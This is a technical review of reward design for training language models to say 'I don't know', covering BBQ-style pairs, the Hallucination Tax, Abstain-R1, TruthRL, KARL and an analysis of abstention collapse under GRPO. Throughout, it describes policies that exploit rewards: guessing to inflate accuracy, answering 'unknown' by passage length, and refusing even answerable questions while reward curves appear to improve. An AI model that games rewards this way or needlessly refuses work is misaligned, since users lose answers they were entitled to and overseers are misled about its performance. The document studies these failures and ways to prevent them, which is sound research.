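*BBQ* was built for evaluation, but its format can also be used for training questions. A designer could reward "unknown" when it is the correct answer, give zero reward to every answer that names nobody, or drop the ambiguous items.

Suppose half the items are ambiguous and each offers two named people and "unknown". The table gives the average reward of four simple policies.

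| Policy | "Unknown" is the key for ambiguous items | Naming nobody always earns 0 | No ambiguous items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "unknown" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always guesses a person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Reads the passage, but guesses if it doesn't say | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Reads the passage, and answers "unknown" if it doesn't say | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

If the answer key for ambiguous questions is "unknown", a policy that always chooses "unknown" earns 1 on the ambiguous half and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. A policy that guesses among the other answers earns 0 on the ambiguous half and is right half the time on the rest, so it averages 0.25. Only a policy that uses the passage in both cases averages 1.

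The other two rules create the same incentives as each other. The zero rule gives every answer to an ambiguous item a reward of zero, so all eight rewards in each group are equal, GRPO makes no update, and the computation spent on the item is wasted.

Both rules sometimes reward naming a person but never reward "unknown". The last two policies in the table therefore earn the same reward, so training does not favour the honest one. In practice it will probably favour guessing, because a policy that is unsure whether the passage contains the answer can only gain by naming someone.

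It is still sensible to give an evasive answer zero reward when the passage settles the question. For example, "the grandmother or the grandson" should get zero if the passage states that the grandson couldn't log in. But it is a mistake to apply this rule to passages that leave the question open.

### Why the pairs and their proportions matter

Pairing the passages prevents a policy from learning to favor "unknown" regardless of the passage. Suppose the policy answers "unknown" four times and "the grandson" four times for each version of the library item. GRPO gives "unknown" an advantage of +1 and "the grandson" −1 in the ambiguous version, and reverses the signs in the version where the grandson keeps asking for help. Since the people, the question and the options are the same, the two updates largely cancel except where they depend on the added sentence. If all the ambiguous items were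 about libraries and all the others about restaurants, the policy could learn to answer by topic instead.

The share of ambiguous items determines how much a shortcut can earn. If 90% of the items are ambiguous, always answering "unknown" earns 0.9, and reading the context adds only 0.1. If 10% are ambiguous, a policy that reads the context but never answers "unknown" earns 0.9, and learning to recognise missing information adds only 0.1. An even split limits both shortcuts to 0.5. But an even split may not match how often ambiguous questions arise in use, and a policy trained on it may answer "unknown" too often.

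The pairs in *BBQ* have a flaw that matters only for training. The disambiguated passage is the ambiguous one with text added, so "unknown" is correct exactly when the passage is short. A policy could earn full reward by answering "unknown" to every short passage and looking up the name in every long one, without judging whether the passage contains the answer.

The developers knew about this pattern. When they checked the items with human annotators, they mixed in 36 short passages that contained the answer and 36 long ones that didn't. They left these out of the published dataset because the models they tested had never seen the data and couldn't have learned the pattern. A policy trained on *BBQ* could learn it, so a designer should add similar items to the training set. The designer also needs a different benchmark for the final test, since a high score on *BBQ* after training on it would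 be weak evidence about bias elsewhere.

Searches have found no reinforcement-learning experiment that trains on pairs of this kind and compares the three rewards. *Open-DeBias* (2025) uses "unknown" as the correct answer for ambiguous passages in its training objective, but does not compare rewards. The closest evidence on the trade-off comes from prompting. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that prompts intended to reduce bias raise accuracy on ambiguous passages but sharply lower it on disambiguated ones. A general shift towards "unknown" would produce this pattern, and a designer who measured accuracy only on ambiguous passages would miss the drop on disambiguated ones.

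### The Hallucination Tax experiment

The best training evidence comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how training only on solvable problems affects a model's refusals, and whether adding a few unsolvable problems can prevent the damage.

To build Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), researchers started with DeepScaleR's 40,307 competition problems and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to make them unanswerable. The model could delete a necessary condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question.

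In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. The altered version leaves out "starting with 1". After ordinary training, a model's answer to this version was 37, based on the assumption that there were 18 numbers. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does give the same average, but so does erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69, so the altered problem has no single answer.

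The reward was the open-ended equivalent of making "unknown" the key:

- On an answerable problem, the correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0.
- On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.

Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. In every prompt, they told the model to put "I don't know." in a box if it didn't know the answer, and the grader checked for exactly those words.

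Training on data with no unanswerable problems lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, from 30% to 8%. The reward explains why the rate fell, since "I don't know" could never earn a reward, while an answer sometimes did.

The next table compares training on only answerable problems with training on a mix in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The refusal columns give the percentage of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer. The last column gives the model's unweighted average accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

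| Model | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | SUM refusals | Accuracy on answerable problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

A 1% share did little for any of the models. At 10%, the three larger models usually refused unanswerable problems. The smallest model barely learned to refuse mathematics problems at 10%, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% at 30%. All four models started with similarly low refusal rates, so the starting rate doesn't explain why the smallest one needed a larger share.

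Accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points on average. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, were on a set of 40 competition problems, so each drop amounts to a few questions. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the problems was unanswerable. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

Refusals also rose on SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. But they tested only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. They also don't report how often the models refused answerable problems, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy came from needless refusals.

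Some of the training labels were also wrong. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems, 87% were properly unanswerable. Training on the rest would reward "I don't know" on problems that may still have had an answer. The two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), which suggests that it is hard to confirm that a competition problem has no answer.

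### Do reasoning models abstain less?

Kirichenko and colleagues studied the same problem in models that were already trained. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including *BBQ* as well as versions of GSM8K and two other tests from which they removed the context needed to answer. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, part of the problem is what training rewards rather than an inability to detect missing information.

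The 24% figure doesn't directly measure the effect of RLVR, because both reasoning models learned by imitating the reasoning of other models. The *Tulu 3* checkpoints are better evidence because comparing them shows the effect of the RLVR stage alone. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this stage reduced abstention. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

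### Rewarding the missing fact

"I don't know" alone gives the user nothing to act on. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward the model for saying what is missing as well as for abstaining. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO on SUM problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. They excluded questions whose meaning is unclear and kept clear questions that can't be answered from the information given.

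| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | none exists |
| Other definite answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and names what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A separate format reward of 1 applies to both kinds of question. A 3-billion-parameter grader model compares the explanation with a stored one.

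This rule reserves "I don't know" for missing information. If the question is answerable but the policy can't solve it, a wrong answer earns 0 and admitting this earns −1. A policy with no chance of solving the problem should therefore abstain only if it assigns a probability above 50% to the question being unanswerable, or above 77% if it can't specify what is missing.

Suppose eight responses to an unanswerable question all earn the same format reward. Two abstain and name the missing fact, two abstain without naming it, and four invent an answer. The mean of the remaining rewards is 0.325, and the advantages are about +1.65, −0.06 and −0.80 respectively. A bare "I don't know" therefore scores slightly below average. If none of the eight had named the missing fact, only the abstentions would have had positive advantages. The reward thus favours any abstention at first, then favours naming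 the missing fact once some responses do so.

Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions. The figures below are percentages, and a stronger model judged the explanations.

| Version | Correct, answerable | "I don't know", answerable | "I don't know", unanswerable | Names what is missing, unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
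| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Penalty of 0.5 instead of 1 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| No reward for the explanation | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

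The full method clearly helped the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Before training, it said "I don't know" more often on the answerable ones. The penalty for needless abstention also mattered. Without it, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0 on an answerable question, as in Shi and colleagues' rule, and the model declined 36.2% of the answerable questions. That figure doesn't apply to the earlier experiment, which used other models and a different mixture, but it shows why needless refusals need to be measured.

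Liang and colleagues' claim that the method preserves performance on answerable questions holds against the untrained model, but not against a version trained without unanswerable questions. That version got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, 10.3 points more than the full method. Most of the difference comes from the full method abstaining on questions that were answerable. On the questions they attempted, the full method was right 71.9% of the time and the other version about 68%.

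The reward for explanations had a modest effect of its own, raising correct explanations from 50.2% to 55.1%. The worked examples mattered much more. A version without them still learned to abstain on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly. Putting five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, also produced a good part of the improvement without any training.

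### Checking an "unknown" verdict

In these experiments, the grader relies on a label that marks a question as unanswerable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *VeriLogic* why that label is hard to verify. They train models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. The model writes an argument for each of the three verdicts in turn, and Lean 4, a formal proof checker, tests any proof or disproof of the statement.

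"Unknown" means that the premises prove neither the statement nor its opposite. A model's failure to prove either one may only mean that it is bad at proofs, so rewarding "unknown" whenever both attempts fail would again confuse missing knowledge with missing information. It would also encourage weak proofs, since a policy that failed at both would be rewarded for answering "unknown".

Chen and colleagues therefore give the "unknown" argument no proof reward. They reward it instead for agreeing with the answer key and with the model's final answer. This avoids the false inference, but the verdict is only as reliable as the key. They kept true and false items only if Lean had accepted a proof, whereas an "unknown" item only had to translate correctly into Lean.

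The full system raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six logic benchmarks from 90.0% to 96.5%, partly by letting the model repair its proofs during the test. The paper doesn't report accuracy on "unknown" items separately. Ordinary GRPO reached 92.7% and a control with random rewards reached 91.9%, so it is hard to tell from the overall scores how much a reward for correct verdicts contributes.

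A grader can sometimes check directly that a passage leaves a question open, using two situations that both fit the passage but give different answers. For the blackboard problem, these are the numbers 1 to 69 with 7 erased and the numbers 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A program can verify both quickly. The grader could ask the policy for such a pair before rewarding "unknown", which would also make it harder for the policy to abstain without working on the problem. The check doesn't work for problems with contradictory conditions, because no situation fits them.

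### Questions with several defensible readings

Sometimes a question gives all the facts, but its wording allows more than one meaning. Suppose Natalia sells 48 clips in April and "half as many more" in May. She may have sold 24 in May, for a total of 72, or half as many again as in April, which would be 72 in May and a total of 120. "Unknown" is a poor reference answer here, since either reading leads to a definite answer.

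**Accepting any reading** means that the key holds both 72 and 120, and either earns 1. This is easy to grade and doesn't penalize a sound interpretation. But it doesn't reward the policy for detecting the ambiguity, and the policy can learn to choose whichever reading is easier to solve. The rule suits training meant to improve arithmetic.

**The reward can require all readings.** A response earns 1 only if it gives both totals and says which reading leads to each. The grader must then extract a set of answers instead of a single number. It must also apply the same rule to clear questions, so that "72 or 120" fails when only 72 is correct. Otherwise the policy will learn to list alternatives for every question.

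A single conditional answer can sometimes cover all the possibilities. Kirichenko and colleagues describe an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't give, but "5 mg for each kilogram your dog weighs" is correct and useful. A grader that accepts only a single number would give this answer no reward.

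One option is to **reward a clarifying question**, such as whether Natalia sold 24 clips in May or 72. A grader model can compare the policy's question with a stored one, as Liang and colleagues do with explanations. Alternatively, a simulated user can reply with the intended reading, and the grader can score the final answer. If the two readings are equally likely and the policy can solve both, answering at once earns 0.5 on average, while asking first earns 1. With a small penalty for asking, say 0.1, asking still earns 0.9 on the ambiguous question. On a clear question, the penalty lowers the reward from 1 to 0.9, so asking raises the reward only when the reply could change the answer.

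## What should "I don't know" earn?

Some questions have a definite answer that the policy doesn't know, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes an open model that gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. A random date is right about once in 365 attempts. Whether training encourages such guesses depends on where the reward for "I don't know" lies between the rewards for wrong and correct answers.

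### The break-even point

Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention a, and a wrong answer −λ. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Answering pays when this exceeds a, which means

p > (a + λ)/(1 + λ)

| Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (always guess) |
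| 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never answer) |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, which makes even the random birthday worth guessing. The second is the examiners' penalty for a four-option question. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, which is better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3, it earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

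Penalising wrong answers by 3 and giving nothing for abstaining sets the same threshold as having no penalty and giving 0.75 for abstaining. The threshold is the position of the abstention reward on a scale from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a correct one, and GRPO's normalisation preserves only that position.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which knows its chance of being right on every question. Training doesn't always reach that policy.

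### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scoring in the first row of the table helps explain why models still make confident false statements. Most popular benchmarks give a blank the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Developers use these scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so the incentive affects models even if nobody trains on the benchmark.

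Their example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might explain that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The same model can then guess under one penalty and abstain under another, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

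They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows each model's average score without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
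| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowers every score, so a developer who follows the leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. The safeguard has no effect when the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so the small gains in the middle column come from a different method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers.

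With a penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raises scores even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly lets one model adapt to how serious an error is. The models did abstain more when the threshold was higher, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

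These results come from prompting models that were already trained. A trainer could also vary the penalty for each question and state it in the prompt, but the training experiments below all use a fixed penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how bad a mistake would be.

### TruthRL: two reward levels against three

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for training with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstention. The ternary reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

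In a group of two responses, one wrong and one abstaining, the binary reward gives both −1, so the policy learns nothing from them. The ternary reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so their advantages are −1 and +1.

In larger groups, the ternary reward can push either way. Suppose a group of eight has two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers:

- The mean reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.83.
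- Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.51.
- Each abstention has an advantage of about +0.30.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.90.

With four correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.25 and an abstention's advantage becomes −0.30. Training therefore favours abstention when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, which roughly tests whether p is below 0.5.

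The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses, averaged over four question-answering benchmarks. In half of the settings, the model received retrieved documents along with the question.

| Model and setting | Untrained | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
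| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention and produced the most correct answers. With the ternary reward, accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower, but the wrong-answer rate fell by 29 to 58 points.

The abstentions were also selective. For Llama with documents, the ternary model abstained on about 37 more questions per hundred than the binary model but gave only about 8 fewer correct answers. Abstaining at random would have reduced correct answers by about 19.

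Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. They scored the results as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and concluded that a reward of 0 was best. The figures are for Llama on CRAG with documents, and the last column gives the score recalculated for a user who values an abstention at half a correct answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong | Abstention worth 0.5 |
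| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Their score gives abstentions the same value as the middle row's reward, so it favours that row. For the user in the last column, the model that was rewarded 0.5 for abstaining is slightly better. In the experiment, the reward shifts behaviour in the expected direction, but the best setting depends on what an abstention is worth to the user.

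Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention according to question difficulty. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question, and if all were wrong, the model earned +1 for abstaining on that question. Adding this rule to the ternary reward lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the labels from the initial sampling went out of date as the policy learned.

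After training on factual questions, Llama still answered nearly all the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It abstained on 2.7% of them, its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

### Raising the abstention reward step by step

Smaller models can react much more sharply. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, which contains four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earned between −0.5 and 0.3. The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses.

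| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first trained row matches the formula's prediction, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining can never beat guessing. After that, Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% and then to 100% over two changes in the reward, while Qwen's changed gradually.

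Granite abstained on every question, which earned 0.30 per question under its reward function. The version trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining would have earned only slightly more under the same function, about 0.32. A designer who watched only the average reward would hardly notice that the model had stopped answering.

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. The jump in Granite's abstention is far too large to be chance. Qwen's accuracy dropped at −0.5 even though it never abstained, which may be noise or may mean that the training itself did some damage.

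On the open-ended problems of the MATH dataset, by contrast, Granite rarely abstained. Before training, it said "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems even when the prompt offered the option, so almost no group contained an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained and got 66% of the problems right.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the model to imitate examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they taught the model that it could abstain but not when it should. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. The researchers compare this with the untrained model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. The result looks much worse compared with reinforcement learning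 alone, because the extra stage reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31.

### Full credit for abstaining

Under the reward in the last row of the threshold table, a policy that always abstains earns the maximum. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used such a reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, but their model did not learn to refuse every question. Their method, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), searches prepared web documents for text that contradicts the response. A response earns 0 if the grader finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a correct answer and "I don't know" both earn 1.

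They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on ordinary chat requests that called for factual content. They then tested it on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain.

| Measure | PopQA | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstentions after training | 55.2% | 27.5% |
| Wrong answers | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
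| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |
| Accuracy when the model must answer | 20.2% → 20.6% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

The last row shows that the model still knew the answers. Only its willingness to give them had changed.

Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why Qwen3-8B kept answering. The model could already express uncertainty before this training, so it did not have to discover how to abstain. The training objective also penalized drift from the starting model, and the easiest way to raise the reward with little drift is to keep the correct answers and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know".

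The way GRPO compares responses probably helps too. If a group contains only correct answers and abstentions, every response earns 1 and the reward produces no update, so the pressure to abstain fades on questions the policy nearly always gets right. Some pressure remains, because at p = 0.9 abstaining still earns 0.1 more on average than answering.

The protection has limits. In another test, a weaker drift penalty led the model to write very short, uninformative responses, which contain little that a document could contradict. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so we can't tell whether longer training would have ended in constant refusal.

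### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the ternary reward that worked in TruthRL could make a policy abstain on every question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real search queries. With a batch size of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention. All the rewards in every group were then 0, so further training could not reduce the abstention.

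Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these made up most of the groups that could influence abstention. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such a group. Because there are only two reward levels, the size of that advantage doesn't depend on how much more reward an abstention earns than a wrong answer. The policy learns to abstain before it has had much chance to learn which questions it can answer.

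Their remedy, KARL, changes the rewards according to what the group contains:

- If at least one response is correct, a correct answer earns +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
- If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this rule and the other half use a plain binary reward, under which a group with only wrong answers and abstentions produces no update. In the second, all questions use this rule. The table shows the results on NQ.

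| Reward | Llama: correct / wrong / abstained | Correct minus wrong | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | −16.6 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Binary | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | +12.6 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 | −26.0 |
| Ternary | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | +23.4 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | +6.8 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | +26.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 | +2.1 |

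KARL kept many more correct answers than the ternary reward. Gao and colleagues report that it also had the best reliability, measured with a formula that penalises frequent abstention. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, KARL is 2.6 points ahead of the ternary reward for Llama but 4.7 points behind it for Qwen. Qwen got only 37% of these questions right even after binary training, so abstaining on most of them is a sensible response to a threshold of 0.5.

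KARL avoids the trap partly by lowering the threshold. If a policy that never abstains gets a question right in 10% of its attempts, 57% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one correct answer. In those groups, abstaining earns no more reward than a wrong answer. This suits a designer who wants the policy to keep trying hard questions, but it is a poor fit where errors do serious harm.

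Both stages mattered. Llama got only 36.0% correct when trained with the new rule from the start. Using only the binary reward in the first stage eliminated abstentions, and the second stage could not restore them because none were left to reward.

The rewards alone do not explain the trap. On NQ without documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model trained with ternary rewards abstained on 25% of the questions, and their Qwen model on 52%. Gao and colleagues trained the same two models with the same rewards, and the abstention rates were 54% and 83%. The two studies used different training questions and settings, which evidently matter a great deal.

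### How a penalty can stop a model from answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a penalty for wrong answers can also stop a policy from answering questions it would get right. They analyze a simplified policy that first chooses to answer with probability P and, if it does, then writes the answer.

Suppose the penalty is 3, and the policy would be right 95% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. Answering an easy question earns 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.8 on average, and answering a hard one earns 4 × 0.2 − 3 = −2.2. Answering only the easy half is best and averages 0.4 over all questions, while answering everything averages −0.7.

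At the start, the policy answers almost everything, and the losses on hard questions push P down. In a neural network, the same parameters control P for every question, so the larger losses on hard questions can also lower P on easy ones. If each question had its own adjustable P, these losses would do no harm, because P would still rise on easy questions.

Once P is low, the reward has little power to raise it again. Che and colleagues write P as a function of a number v, called a logit, which the network computes and which can take any value. The effect of the reward on v is

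P(1 − P) × (average gain from answering)

The first factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. If a policy almost never answers, training almost never samples the answers that would have earned a reward.

The KL anchor should prevent this. It is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. But the anchor's pull on v is

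β × P(1 − P) × (distance of v from its starting value)

where β is the strength of the anchor. It contains the same P(1 − P), so it fades together with the reward.

For example, suppose P starts at 0.99. When P has fallen to 0.5, v has moved by 4.6. When P has fallen to 0.0001, v has moved by 13.8, which is three times as far, but the pull back is about 800 times weaker.

The total penalty for drifting is also limited. For a policy that started at P = 0.99, refusing every question adds a divergence of only 4.6 per question. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, which is small compared with the 0.7 the policy gains by not answering. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would avoid the problem, because the penalty would then grow without limit as P approached zero, but standard training does not do this.

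Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.7 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. A designer has to track the share of questions answered to notice the problem.

In this analysis, collapse requires all three of these conditions: answering everything loses reward on average, the questions share a bounded mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and the policy can abstain during training.

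### How normalisation turns every penalty into 1

GRPO adds a separate problem. When the policy rarely answers, a typical group of eight contains at most one answer and at least seven abstentions. Suppose the answer is wrong, the penalty is 9, and abstaining earns 0:

- The mean reward is −9/8 = −1.125.
- The standard deviation is 9 × √7/8 ≈ 2.98.
- The wrong answer has an advantage of (−9 + 1.125)/2.98 ≈ −2.65.

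The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, because the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages in a group with only two reward levels. If the one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65. For a group of G responses with only one answer, the two values are ±√(G − 1).

Right and wrong answers now count equally, as if the penalty were 1, so training favours answering whenever p is above 0.5. The designer chose a penalty of 9 to set the threshold at 0.9. When p is between 0.5 and 0.9, the designer wanted the policy to abstain, but training pushes a policy that rarely answers to answer more often.

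When answers become more common, groups contain several of them and the intended penalty takes effect again. Che and colleagues calculate that the policy then settles at an answer rate of roughly 1/G on those questions. This rate depends on the group size, G, instead of the penalty.

Dr. GRPO and similar methods keep the intended penalty because they leave out the division, but they are still vulnerable to the collapse described above. DAPO's filter, which discards groups with equal rewards, doesn't help either. It makes each training step more effective but uses more samples per step, and the two effects cancel exactly.

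### The Qwen2.5 experiments

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, so they could read P directly. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose reward. They used a method that subtracts a mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation could not have caused the result.

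The researchers tracked 500 new questions of the kind the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median P on these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had not lost the knowledge, because when they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged. The median P stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had suppressed answers to the easy ones. After the collapse, the updates from both the reward and the anchor were practically zero, as the theory predicts.

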